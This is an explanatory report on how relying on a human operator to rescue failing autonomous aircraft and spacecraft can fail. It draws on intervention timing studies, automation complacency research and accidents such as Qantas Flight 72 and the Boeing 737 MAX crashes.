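# Human intervention as a safeguard in autonomous aircraft and spacecraft, and how it fails

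## What it means to rely on a human operator as the last safeguard

An autonomous aerospace system is an aircraft or spacecraft that makes many of its own decisions. *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a US professional society, defines it as a system that "achieves goals within delegated and bounded authority" with little or no direct human control. Someone sets the vehicle's goal and limits, and the vehicle chooses how to reach the goal within those limits. Designers often keep a human operator in reserve, who may be a pilot on board or a remote pilot on the ground. A design has a human fallback if it relies on the operator to take over or correct the vehicle when it fails.

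After a discussion with Oxford University academics and other companies, the French aerospace and defence company Thales called falling back on human intervention "a key facet of security" for autonomous systems, and in the next sentence called the idea "fraught with peril". Both statements appear in its undated summary of the discussion, *Aerospace; human intervention and the importance of collaboration in AI*. Paul Gosling, chief technology officer of Thales UK, took part in the discussion and published a shorter version of the summary, *Aerospace*, through the British technology trade association techUK in March 2022.

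The two versions differ slightly on the pilot. Thales asks what happens if there is no well-trained pilot in the cockpit, a problem that hiring and training could fix. It then adds a further problem that training may not fix, which is that even with such a pilot, the system might have become so unstable that it poses a real threat. Gosling combines these points, saying that an unstable system can pose a threat whether or not a well-trained pilot is there, so the missing pilot is largely no longer a separate concern.

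Gosling also shortens Thales's argument about attention, keeping the complacency and the loss of skill but leaving out concentration. Thales reasons that intervening takes concentration, which is likely to drop once a person relies on the automation. On this argument, better automation makes the person less dependable, and eventually their skill deteriorates.

Relying on a human operator as the last safeguard raises four concerns. Nobody competent may be there to take over. The vehicle may be unrecoverable by the time somebody tries. The operator may be present and capable but not watching, or may be watching but no longer able to fly well enough. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. Simulator practice improves a pilot's rusty skills, but it doesn't help if no pilot could recover the vehicle. Similarly, a louder alarm can regain a distracted operator's attention but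 can't help someone who never learned to fly the aircraft by hand.

Both versions are short lists of talking points, without an accident, an experiment or a failure rate to back them. They are decent evidence of what people in the industry worry about, but not of how often those problems occur. Thales repeated the point about complacency and fading skill in *Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a white paper on defence, again without data. It added the opposite risk that operators who trust the automation too little may not use it, or may misuse it.

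Both versions of the discussion also give the human fallback a second role, as part of the argument for letting the vehicle fly at all. Thales wrote that developers will never have enough data without many years of field trials, and that they cannot always prove a system is secure. They can, however, show that it is as safe as is reasonably practical and that human intervention is feasible. Feasibility is a low standard, because a pilot with a working control stick and a button to disconnect the autopilot meets it but can still intervene too late.

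### Approving an action and supervising a machine

How much the operator can do depends on who has the authority to act. The Thales white paper distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine makes recommendations and a person makes the key decisions. With a human on the loop, the machine carries out certain tasks on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody supervises in real time, and the machine usually works within tightly defined scenarios that people approved beforehand.

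The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) warns pilots of nearby aircraft and may advise them to climb or descend. AIAA classes it as a decision aid because it recommends an action but does not take it.

If the operator does nothing, a machine that needs approval does not act, but a machine that needs only supervision carries on, whether it is right or wrong. No on-screen question prompts the supervisor to think, so they have to notice the fault unaided and then decide that it is bad enough to act on. Human fallback mostly means supervision, which is the harder job. Thales considers supervision suitable for time-critical, high-tempo missions, which also give the supervisor the least time to notice a fault.

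People in the field use these terms inconsistently. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research, stretches "human in the loop" to cover supervising, intervening and overriding as well as making the final decision. The EU's drone regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) departs further from AIAA's usage by defining "autonomous operation" as an operation in which the remote pilot is not able to intervene. An autonomous aircraft can therefore have a human fallback under AIAA's definition but not under the EU's. A manufacturer who argues that a drone is safe because its pilot can always step in is describing a drone that is not operating autonomously under the EU definition.

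Human–machine teaming is the attempt to design the person's job and the machine's job as one joint system, with tasks, authority and communication worked out together. AIAA's version assigns each side the work it does best, so people manage unexpected situations and machines make quick decisions at scale. For this to work, AIAA adds, the human has to know what the system is doing, why it did it and what it will do next. The white paper also mentions the reverse of the human fallback, in which automation serves as a "less capable backup" to a person.

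### Failures that nobody planned for

Engineers already automate the response to many faults. In fault detection, isolation and recovery, the vehicle identifies a fault, isolates the part responsible and applies a corrective action that the designers prepared in advance. This works only for faults the designers anticipated. AIAA observes that today's aerospace systems "largely rely on humans" to deal with complex failures and with events the designers did not foresee. When an accident exposes a gap, the industry either trains pilots more or adds requirements for the vehicle's design and testing.

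The strongest reason for having an operator is that a person may be able to handle faults nobody foresaw, but this role also makes the operator's job harder. If the automation handles every foreseen fault, the operator will face fewer faults, and they will tend to be unfamiliar ones that no checklist or simulator exercise covers.

AIAA's remark is the considered opinion of an eight-member task force from universities, government and industry, and is not based on a count of incidents. It is not wholly independent of the Thales discussion, because one of the eight was Danette Allen, whom both Thales and Gosling quote as a NASA researcher. Still, the task force goes further than Thales or Gosling in treating the reliance on humans as a significant gap in the development of autonomous systems, since human intervention will not always be possible.

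An uncrewed vehicle in trouble can sometimes wait for a human operator to attend to it. A spacecraft may enter a "safe mode", cycle its power and wait for the ground to re-establish contact, while an aircraft may circle. Both are forms of human fallback. AIAA points out that waiting for contact, at the risk of running out of fuel and crashing, is not viable with people on board or when an enemy is nearby.

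### Accident and attack

Safety usually concerns accidental failure, while security concerns deliberate attack. In slides for Thales, Davies (2022) relates the two through confidence. A system is resilient if people have justified and lasting confidence that it will function as expected, and it is secure if that confidence still holds "in the face of an Adversary". According to the original Thales summary, older systems were not designed to account for an adversary's "intelligent misbehaviour".

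The distinction affects hardware design. *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003), the printed text of a 1989 lecture to control engineers, puts the failure rate of even the very best electronic equipment at one failure in every 1,000 to 10,000 operating hours. That is far too often for an aircraft that cannot fly without its computers, so designers install several copies of the control system and use a majority vote among their outputs. Surviving *f* failures by simple majority requires 2*f* + 1 copies, which means three copies for one failure and five for two.

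Voting doesn't work when all the copies fail in the same way at once, as they will if they share a design error, because they still agree with each other. An attacker who finds a flaw in the shared software could cause such a failure deliberately. Designers guard against shared design errors by adding a backup that is designed differently. NASA's X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings, had three digital channels and three analogue backup channels with much simpler control laws.

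A human pilot is an appealing safeguard against both accidents and attacks. Of the available backups, a person seems the most different from the flight software, and a bug or an intruder's code in that software does not directly corrupt the pilot's judgement. The pilot also does not always need to know the cause of a problem before responding. If the aircraft is descending when it should be level, the first thing to do may well be the same whether a sensor has frozen or somebody has tampered with it.

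This independence is only partial, though, because the operator learns about the vehicle largely through its instruments, and a remote pilot has hardly anything else to go on. An attacker can target the instrument the operator trusts and strike when the operator is busiest, whereas an accident would do either only by chance. In a post about defence AI in general, LASR wrote that "Oversight alone can't catch what it can't see". The post offers argument without measurements, but the point applies directly to aircraft. LASR concludes that human oversight is a necessary safeguard for now, but not a sufficient one.

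Some safety researchers prefer a less firm line between safety and security. Young and Leveson (2015), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, argue that both professions have the same basic task, preventing losses. In her slides for *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson defines safety as the absence of losses, including intentional ones. This is a sensible way to set goals for a whole system. AIAA reports that security specialists often work in different organisations from the people who deploy autonomy, and this approach would help with that problem. The older distinction is still useful for judging a human fallback, because an attacker can target the fallback itself.

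### Three meanings of "unstable"

Thales and Gosling both rely on the word "unstable" without defining it. It can mean at least three things, and how much a trained pilot helps depends on which one is meant.

Control engineers call a vehicle open-loop unstable if, without active control, a small disturbance makes it move ever faster away from its intended state. An aircraft is unstable in this way if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity, because a gust that raises the nose a little also increases the lift, which pushes the nose up further. Designers do this on purpose because a conventional stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down to keep it balanced, which works against the lift and adds weight. Grauer (2025) explains in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* that NASA's X-59, a research aircraft meant to fly supersonically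 with a quieter boom, is unstable in pitch and needs a flight control system to stabilise it. The instability is not a problem while the control system works. If the system stops, the pilot's chances of recovering depend on how fast the aircraft diverges, and some aircraft diverge too fast for a human to control.

"Unstable" can also describe a vehicle that has gone outside the range in which its controls can bring it back. Stein stressed that any system with an unstable component is only locally stable, however good its controller, because control surfaces can move only so far and so fast. In the simplest case, suppose a deviation *x* grows at a rate *px*, where *p* measures how strongly the vehicle diverges, and the controls can push back with strength at most *u*. Once *px* is larger than *u*, the deviation keeps growing whatever anyone commands. The point of no return is therefore *x*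 = *u*/*p*, which is smaller for a more unstable vehicle.

The vehicle may also give little warning before it goes out of control. Stein showed simulations of a controller for the X-29 with limits on how fast the control surfaces could move. Small commands produced orderly responses, although the aircraft overshot its target by about 100%. Larger commands drove the surfaces to their speed limit, and commands only slightly larger than those made the aircraft diverge. A pilot who takes over past that point has only the same control surfaces the computer had, which are not enough to recover the aircraft.

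The remaining sense is software that behaves erratically. According to AIAA, a trained neural network controller will usually respond the same way to the same situation, but a slightly different situation could produce a drastically different action. The risk is then hard for engineers to quantify, because measures such as the mean time between failures suit parts that wear out and fit complex software poorly. Davies calls it a paradox that digital systems can be both unpredictable and deterministic. This is the most hopeful of the three cases for the operator, because the airframe may be sound, and a pilot who recognises the trouble and disconnects the software may get a flyable aircraft back.

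Thales's phrase about a system that has "become" unstable fits erratic software or a vehicle that has left its controllable range. Gosling's wording is loose enough to include an airframe that is unstable by design. A vehicle can be unstable in several of these ways at once. Erratic software can push an aircraft outside its controllable range before the operator understands what is happening. If the airframe is open-loop unstable, the software that the pilot wants to switch off may be the only thing keeping the aircraft in the air.

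## The steps of an intervention and the time they take

An operator who rescues a failing vehicle has to notice that something is wrong, understand the problem, decide what to do and then do it. After that the vehicle has to respond. The rescue works only if all of this fits into the time available:

notice + understand + decide + act + vehicle recovers < time until the vehicle is unrecoverable

The time available to intervene starts when the fault occurs, which can be well before an alarm sounds. A pilot who reacts within two seconds of the alarm may still be too late if the fault has been building for a minute.

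The time available to intervene depends on the vehicle and where it is. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a research review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a 1979 study in which military pilots ranked failures by danger and urgency. Total engine failure almost always came near the top on both counts, but a pilot flying high and fast has longer to deal with it. If an aircraft is open-loop unstable, meaning that disturbances grow unless the controls correct them, the time available depends on how long a disturbance takes to double, and a person may not even notice the fault in that time.

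In January 2009, birds knocked out both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, about 2,800 feet above New York. The crew knew at once what had happened and started the checklist for a double engine failure, but it was long and written for failures at much higher altitudes, so they ran out of time to finish it. The captain landed on the Hudson River and everybody survived. According to Chandra and colleagues, the whole event took just under four minutes.

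The vehicle's own response can take a substantial part of the time. When the collision avoidance system TCAS issues its first instruction to climb or descend, the FAA expects the pilot to start the manoeuvre within five seconds, accelerating at a quarter of gravity until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute. Reaching that rate from level flight takes about three more seconds. About eight seconds can therefore pass before the aircraft reaches the intended rate, even though TCAS has already detected the danger and selected the manoeuvre.

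An intervention that starts on time can still be inadequate. In a 1986 Flight Safety Foundation study, pilots responded within about five seconds to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but in many of the encounters they raised the nose too slowly and too little to survive. In an experiment that measured only the time until the first movement of the controls, those responses would have counted as successes.

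In a real intervention, the steps can also overlap or repeat, so the total time may differ from the sum of the steps. A pilot can save time by leveling the wings while still working out the cause. But if the pilot gets the cause wrong, they may have to start again with less time left.

### The odds of getting through every step

Suppose an operator notices 90% of dangerous faults, understands 90% of those they notice, chooses a suitable response to 95% of those they understand, and carries it out in time to save the vehicle in 90% of those cases. The operator saves 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 69% of the vehicles and loses the other 31%, although no single step fails more than 10% of the time.

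These figures are only illustrative, but they give an idea of how much a demanding safety target asks of a person. Designers of large airliners commonly aim for no more than one catastrophe in a billion flight hours. If a fault that would destroy the aircraft without intervention occurs once in 100,000 hours, the operator may fail in only one fault out of 10,000:

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

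An operator who fails 31% of the time fails about 3,000 times as often as the target of about one failure in 10,000 attempts allows. To meet the target, the operator could fail at each of the four steps only about once in 40,000 attempts. The alternative is to make the dangerous faults rarer, so that the operator doesn't need to be as reliable.

The figures can be multiplied only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. The figure for understanding has to be the share of *noticed* faults that the operator understands. The figure for acting has to come from operators who have already spent time noticing, understanding and deciding. An instructor who announces a fault and then measures how well pilots deal with it will get a different number, because those pilots still have all their time. Suppose 90% of them succeed, but only half succeed when they have had to diagnose the fault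 unaided. The chance that every step succeeds then drops from 69% to 38%.

A similar mistake can make a second pilot look more useful than they are. If each of two pilots misses one fault in 100, multiplying those rates suggests that both will miss one in 10,000, which would just meet the target. But this assumes that their errors are independent, and both pilots may be reading displays that depend on the same faulty sensor. If one fault in 100 produces indications that would fool anybody, adding a second pilot barely reduces the chance of missing a fault.

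### How often pilots succeed

Airline pilots regularly handle malfunctions, mostly without an accident. Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a set of NASA slides, estimated how often this happens. There were 244 million jet departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016, including 388 accidents. Earlier researchers had implicated human error in 70% to 80% of accidents, and Holbrook used the higher figure to estimate that about 310 of the 388 involved human error. He assumed that pilots intervene to manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights, or 48.8 million flights.

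*The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), published by the US pilots' union ALPA, gives a ratio of more than 157,000 interventions for every accident involving human error. Holbrook himself called the calculation "a thought experiment", but it works well as a reply to people who count only pilots' mistakes. Leaving out the accidents that pilots prevent makes removing the pilot look safer than it is. Uber, for instance, cited pilot error in 2016 as a reason to move to full autonomy as quickly as possible.

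The 20% is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from a 2013 report by PARC/CAST, a joint working group of the FAA and the aviation industry, which used data from trained observers on 9,155 normal flights. The observers recorded an aircraft malfunction as a "threat" on 20% of those flights. That is a weaker claim than Holbrook's, because a threat is something the crew has to deal with, which may only mean monitoring it. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) also went further than the observers, describing these malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention".

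Even if crews did intervene on all of those flights, most of the aircraft would probably have landed safely anyway. The two numbers in the ratio also describe different situations, since an accident can involve human error without any malfunction. Investigators identified a malfunction as a factor in only 15% of the 26 accidents that PARC/CAST reviewed.

A designer therefore can't use the tally to determine whether pilots meet a standard of one failure in 10,000 dangerous faults, because nobody knows what share of the malfunctions would have destroyed the aircraft. If the share was one in 1,000, pilots faced about 48,800 such faults over the decade, and counting all 310 accidents as failures to handle them gives a rate of about one in 157. If the share was one in ten, the same calculation gives about one in 15,700. NASA and the FAA ran tests in a Boeing 737-800 simulator partly for this reason.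 *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* acknowledges that little or no quantitative data existed on how many accidents crews avert.

Successful interventions are hard to count partly because few are recorded. Pilots and air traffic controllers told Holbrook and colleagues that people regard adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job, so they don't report it. The NASA team instead looked for successes in recorded flight data. They took 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet during descent, and used an algorithm to find the patterns that came before the excess speed. Some of the other flights showed the same patterns, but their pilots reset the speed or slowed the descent in time. This seems a better way to count rescues than the tally, since it at least identifies flights that were heading for trouble.

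Serious incidents give better evidence of what people add. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues report in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that malfunctions were a threat in 55% of major incidents in which pilots prevented a potential catastrophe. In over 45% of those cases, the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Because the sample includes only incidents in which pilots succeeded, it can't be used to estimate their success rate, but it supports the claim that people can sometimes handle faults nobody planned for.

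### Recovering without a diagnosis

During the intervention on Qantas Flight 72, the crew never completed one of the steps. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330's autopilot disconnected unexpectedly in cruise. Two minutes later the aircraft dropped suddenly, then again later. False spikes in the data on angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, combined with a flaw in the flight control computer's software logic to cause the drops.

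The same malfunction flooded the cockpit with alerts, some real and some spurious. Each new caution went to the top of a scrolling list, and some faults kept coming back, so the crew couldn't work through the list or clear it. The captain did not diagnose the problem in flight, but he found that he could fly by the first officer's displays and the standby instruments. He flew by hand, cautiously in case the aircraft dropped again, and diverted to land as soon as he could. Nobody died, but many of the occupants were not wearing seat belts when the aircraft dropped, and 12 people were seriously injured.

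The crew of Flight 72 was highly experienced but had no specific training for this fault. Chandra and colleagues think experience mattered in the accidents they reviewed, and that experienced crews made timely, effective decisions. But they call their insights somewhat speculative, because these go beyond what the accident reports directly state. Even with a good crew, people on board Flight 72 hit the ceiling before the captain could act, though he then kept the situation from getting worse.

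Chandra and colleagues read 20 reports that pilots submitted to NASA's confidential incident database. The crews had trouble diagnosing the malfunction in about half of the cases and couldn't fix it in flight in nearly all of them. Most diverted or turned back. Deciding when to stop troubleshooting and head for an airport was also difficult, because looking for the cause used up time the crew might need for landing.

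### The A320 that corrected itself

The sudden dive of JetBlue Flight 1230 could easily be mistaken for another case of pilots rescuing an aircraft. The Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark on 30 October 2025, cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air, when its nose dropped. It lost about 100 feet of height and 22 people had minor injuries, according to Adam Report (2026), a blog that reprinted the account of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The crew chose to divert to Tampa, and the rest of the flight was uneventful.

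The autopilot ended the dive, according to preliminary information from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA) in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*. The uncontrolled movement lasted about four to five seconds "before autopilot corrected". JetBlue's report to the FAA, included in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, also says that the autopilot stayed on. After the correction, the crew began a precautionary descent, as AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) reported, and took the aircraft to the nearest suitable help for the injured.

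Technicians traced the dive to one of the computers that move the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that control pitch and roll. Airbus said that intense solar radiation could corrupt the data in these computers. The BEA's notice instead places the dive during a switchover from one computer to another. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that the passengers suing the two companies emphasize this difference. The two accounts may be compatible, because corrupted data could have triggered the switchover. The passengers also allege that JetBlue already knew about a recurring fault.

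The European regulator issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to fit computers without the fault. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported the regulator's warning that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command. A pilot would have had little chance of helping during those four or five seconds, because the autopilot had finished correcting the dive before most people could have recognised it and taken hold of the controls.

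### How quickly designers expect pilots to respond

To certify a new aircraft, a manufacturer has to show the regulator what happens after each failure, which often depends on how fast the pilot reacts. In climb, cruise and descent, the FAA's 2018 flight-test guide for large airliners accepts a delay of three seconds between a pilot recognising an autopilot malfunction and correcting it. On approach and just after take-off, when the crew should be watching closely, it accepts one second.

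Real pilots can take much longer. In a 1997 simulator study, summarised by Chandra and colleagues, Beringer and Harris gave general-aviation pilots four kinds of autopilot failure. In one, the pitch trim ran away nose-up. Trim holds the nose at a given angle without the pilot having to push or pull, and runaway trim keeps moving when it shouldn't. The 25 pilots took an average of 10.46 seconds to respond, and all but one took more than three seconds.

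The only real fix was to pull a circuit breaker. After their first action, pilots took another 35.4 seconds on average to do this, with times ranging from about 5 to 110 seconds. Only three pilots gave the best response, holding down the disconnect button and then pulling the breaker. Most of the others started well enough, so their first reaction did not reliably indicate how long the whole intervention would take.

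Because the pilots' times varied so widely, a designer has to allow for the slow pilots as well as the average one. If the aircraft had become unrecoverable after 60 seconds, the average pilot would have had about 14 seconds to spare, but the slowest would have been nearly a minute too late.

The 10.46 seconds include the time the subjects took to notice the fault, whereas the FAA's three seconds begin once the pilot has recognised it. The subjects were also not airline pilots, who fly in pairs and train more often. The experiment therefore does not show that people are three times slower than the FAA assumes, but it does show that a time limit starting at recognition leaves out the time needed to notice the fault.

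The speed at which a fault develops also affects how easily pilots notice it. Beringer and Harris found that pilots most easily detected a fast roll, at 6 degrees per second, and had the most difficulty diagnosing a pitch change of 0.2 degrees per second, which takes 50 seconds to tilt the aircraft by 10 degrees. A slow fault gives the pilot more time, but the pilot may not notice it for most of that time.

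A quick response is most realistic when the pilot has rehearsed for one specific cue. The 1979 military study called such decisions "anticipatory", and typical examples are ejecting and abandoning a take-off. The pilot has already decided what to do and only has to recognise the cue. The study distinguished these from decisions about malfunctions with ambiguous cues, or several faults at once, where the pilot has to work out which procedure applies. An unforeseen fault has no procedure and its cues may be misleading, so the pilot has to devise a response from general knowledge of the aircraft.

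### Surprise

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but they usually have a good idea of which ones are coming. In a 2013 study, Casner and colleagues presented 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with stalls, wind shear and engine failures, both in the familiar form used in training and in less predictable circumstances. The pilots responded promptly and consistently to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower and varied more from pilot to pilot.

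In 2017, Landman and colleagues found a similar effect on the quality of the response. They had 20 airline pilots recover from stalls in a moving-base simulator, sometimes with warning and sometimes without. The pilots had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall came as a surprise. Both samples were small. Pilots in a simulator also expect something to go wrong, so even an unannounced event surprises them less than it would in an aircraft. This suggests the experiments probably understate the effect.

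Surprise also affects memory. In 2005 Au sat 16 Boeing 737 pilots in front of a poster of the cockpit and described the symptoms of five failures, including runaway stabiliser trim. He didn't tell them that he was testing their recall of emergency procedures. Even in a quiet room with no alarms and no danger, the pilots had difficulty identifying the failures and picking the right procedure, and they left out steps or did them in the wrong order.

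Some procedures required pilots to memorise many steps. In 2014, Burian counted the steps that airlines expected pilots to know by heart and found ten in one carrier's runaway stabiliser checklist for the 737NG, the generation before the 737 MAX. Three years later, the FAA advised airlines to avoid memorised steps where possible and otherwise to keep to three.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing relied on pilots to recognise and stop runaway stabiliser trim when it designed the 737 MAX. The aircraft's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. If the angle of attack was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose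 down.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down. One activation could move the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switch on the control column, but MCAS would start again five seconds after the pilot let go if the sensor still showed a high angle. To stop it permanently, the crew had to recognise the problem as a stabiliser runaway and cut off power to the trim motor with two switches.

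Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would do roughly this and would start countering the unwanted movement within about four seconds. But investigators for the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the outcome catastrophic.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after false angle-of-attack readings set off MCAS. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed after take-off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The Flight Safety Foundation's *‘A Gap’* records that all 346 people on the two aircraft died.

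The false reading had other effects, which made the fault so hard to understand. It set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an imminent stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude on one side of the cockpit, so the two pilots' displays disagreed. These effects began around lift-off. MCAS activated only when the crews retracted the flaps, and by then they had other explanations to consider and other checklists to look for. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight crew manual.

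On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times, and each time the captain trimmed the nose back up. He did not identify the problem as a runaway stabiliser. When he handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were shorter, the nose-down movement built up and the aircraft dived into the sea. The crew had been countering the trim for minutes without understanding the problem, so a slow first reaction doesn't explain the crash.

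Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. An off-duty pilot was sitting in the cockpit, and the crew eventually switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. The intervention succeeded, which shows that the fault was survivable. But it took a third person who wasn't busy flying, and a safeguard that depends on having such a person aboard is rather unreliable.

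The Ethiopian crew got further through the steps than the Lion Air captain. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the stabiliser procedure, and the crew followed it by cutting off the electric trim. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. By then the aircraft, still at take-off power, was flying so fast that the air loads on the tail made the wheel too hard to turn. The crew turned the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived.

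Investigators agreed about the role of MCAS and the false sensor data but disagreed about how much the pilots' actions mattered. Indonesia's final report in 2019 listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about crew response, the reliance on one sensor and mistakes in maintenance. Ethiopia's final report in 2022 concentrated on MCAS, and the American and French investigators formally objected that it paid too little attention to what the crew had done, such as leaving the engines at high power. The objection is fair, because a complete account of the accident should cover the crew's actions. But it doesn't justify Boeing's assumption about how crews would respond, because ordinary crews facing that many alarms will sometimes forget to reduce power.

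In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019), the NTSB expressed concern that the crews' responses did not match what Boeing had assumed when it assessed the hazard. It also found that FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the way MCAS would move the stabiliser, but left out the false sensor reading that sets off the other alarms. The figure from those tests therefore applied to pilots handling one clear problem, not to pilots facing many.

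NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews in two 737 Max accidents "did not react" as Boeing and the FAA had assumed (AIN, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019). The following month, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, criticised the FAA and Boeing for examining MCAS piecemeal, without fully evaluating how it would affect the aircraft and its crew. It urged the FAA to build human factors into the whole certification process.

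### What has changed since

The NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It wanted Boeing to reconsider how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses on the 737 MAX, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not act as assumed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the NTSB also asked for the same reassessment on most other passenger aircraft, and for "robust tools and methods" to check assumptions about pilots' responses during certification.

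Boeing's fix for MCAS mostly reduced what the pilot has to do. In the version that returned to service at the end of 2020, the software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It acts only once for each high-angle event, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. This is more dependable than training alone because it makes the dangerous fault much rarer and gives the crew more time to deal with it.

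Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. For significant changes to an existing airliner design, the Act calls for safety assessments that consider how a failure affects the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. It doesn't specify a number of seconds, which seems sensible because the time varies so much with the fault. But a manufacturer still has to find out what is realistic for a new cockpit and a fault that no crew has yet experienced.

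Engineers have not agreed on how to do that. After the 737 MAX accidents, regulators asked two committees of SAE, an engineering standards body, to include human responses in the process for assessing aircraft safety. By 2025 a subcommittee had started drafting reports on how human-factors specialists and safety engineers should work together. Manufacturers run their own tests with pilots in simulators, but Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry document on how to validate the assumptions, or on what evidence should count. They expect the problem to grow with new electric aircraft, because manufacturers are changing what the pilot does and so can't rely on decades of experience with conventional cockpits.

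## How attention and flying skill fade when automation is reliable

A pilot who responds quickly in a certification test may respond more slowly after years of flying with automation that rarely fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from the flight deck.

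Her argument starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and so automates as much of the job as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, mostly watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong. At that point the system is probably misbehaving and may need unusual actions to control it, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average. But the automation has taken away the ordinary work that kept the operator in practice.

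An operator who has lost the fine timing of manual control may overcorrect and set the system oscillating, and then can't easily tell whether the fault or their own poor control is to blame. They also forget how the system works, because knowledge is harder to recall when it is rarely used. And when they take over, they know too little about what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over from automation within seconds has no time to do this.

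Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in asking people to monitor automation. A company installs automation because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For instance, an autopilot may hold the wings level against a growing imbalance until it no longer can, leaving the pilot with a problem that is already severe.

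She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Her five-page paper reports no experiment of its own, so it is best read as a set of predictions. The predictions about attention and skill need separate tests, because attention can lapse within an hour while skill fades over months or years.

### Watching automation that seldom fails

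Bainbridge concluded from laboratory vigilance studies done around 1950 that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, which leaves the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

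Automation complacency means checking automation less when it has so far been reliable. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 subjects that provided what the researchers called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described an experiment of the same design, with 24 adults, in more detail.

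The subjects did three jobs at once on a simple computer flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick, managed the fuel by hand, and caught any malfunctions missed by an automatic routine that monitored four meters and corrected faults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes, and the routine missed some of them. The subjects knew from the start that the automation was imperfect.

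For half the subjects, the automation's reliability never changed. In every ten-minute block, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for some of them and nine (56.25%) for the rest. For the other half of the subjects, reliability alternated between these two levels. Both groups started with similar detection rates, but the group with varying reliability soon did better. After the fourth block it was catching more than 80% of the failures, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the other group.

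Average reliability was about 72% in both groups, so seeing more failures doesn't explain why the varying group did better. Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose automation consistently missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes still did not stay alert.

Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) also found that subjects detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task. This doesn't contradict Bainbridge's claim that people can't watch a quiet display for long, because even at the higher reliability the subjects had 12 failures an hour to catch. Real cockpit automation seldom fails. The experiments therefore show that people neglect automation when they have other work to do, but not that a pilot with nothing else to do would stay alert through a long uneventful cruise.

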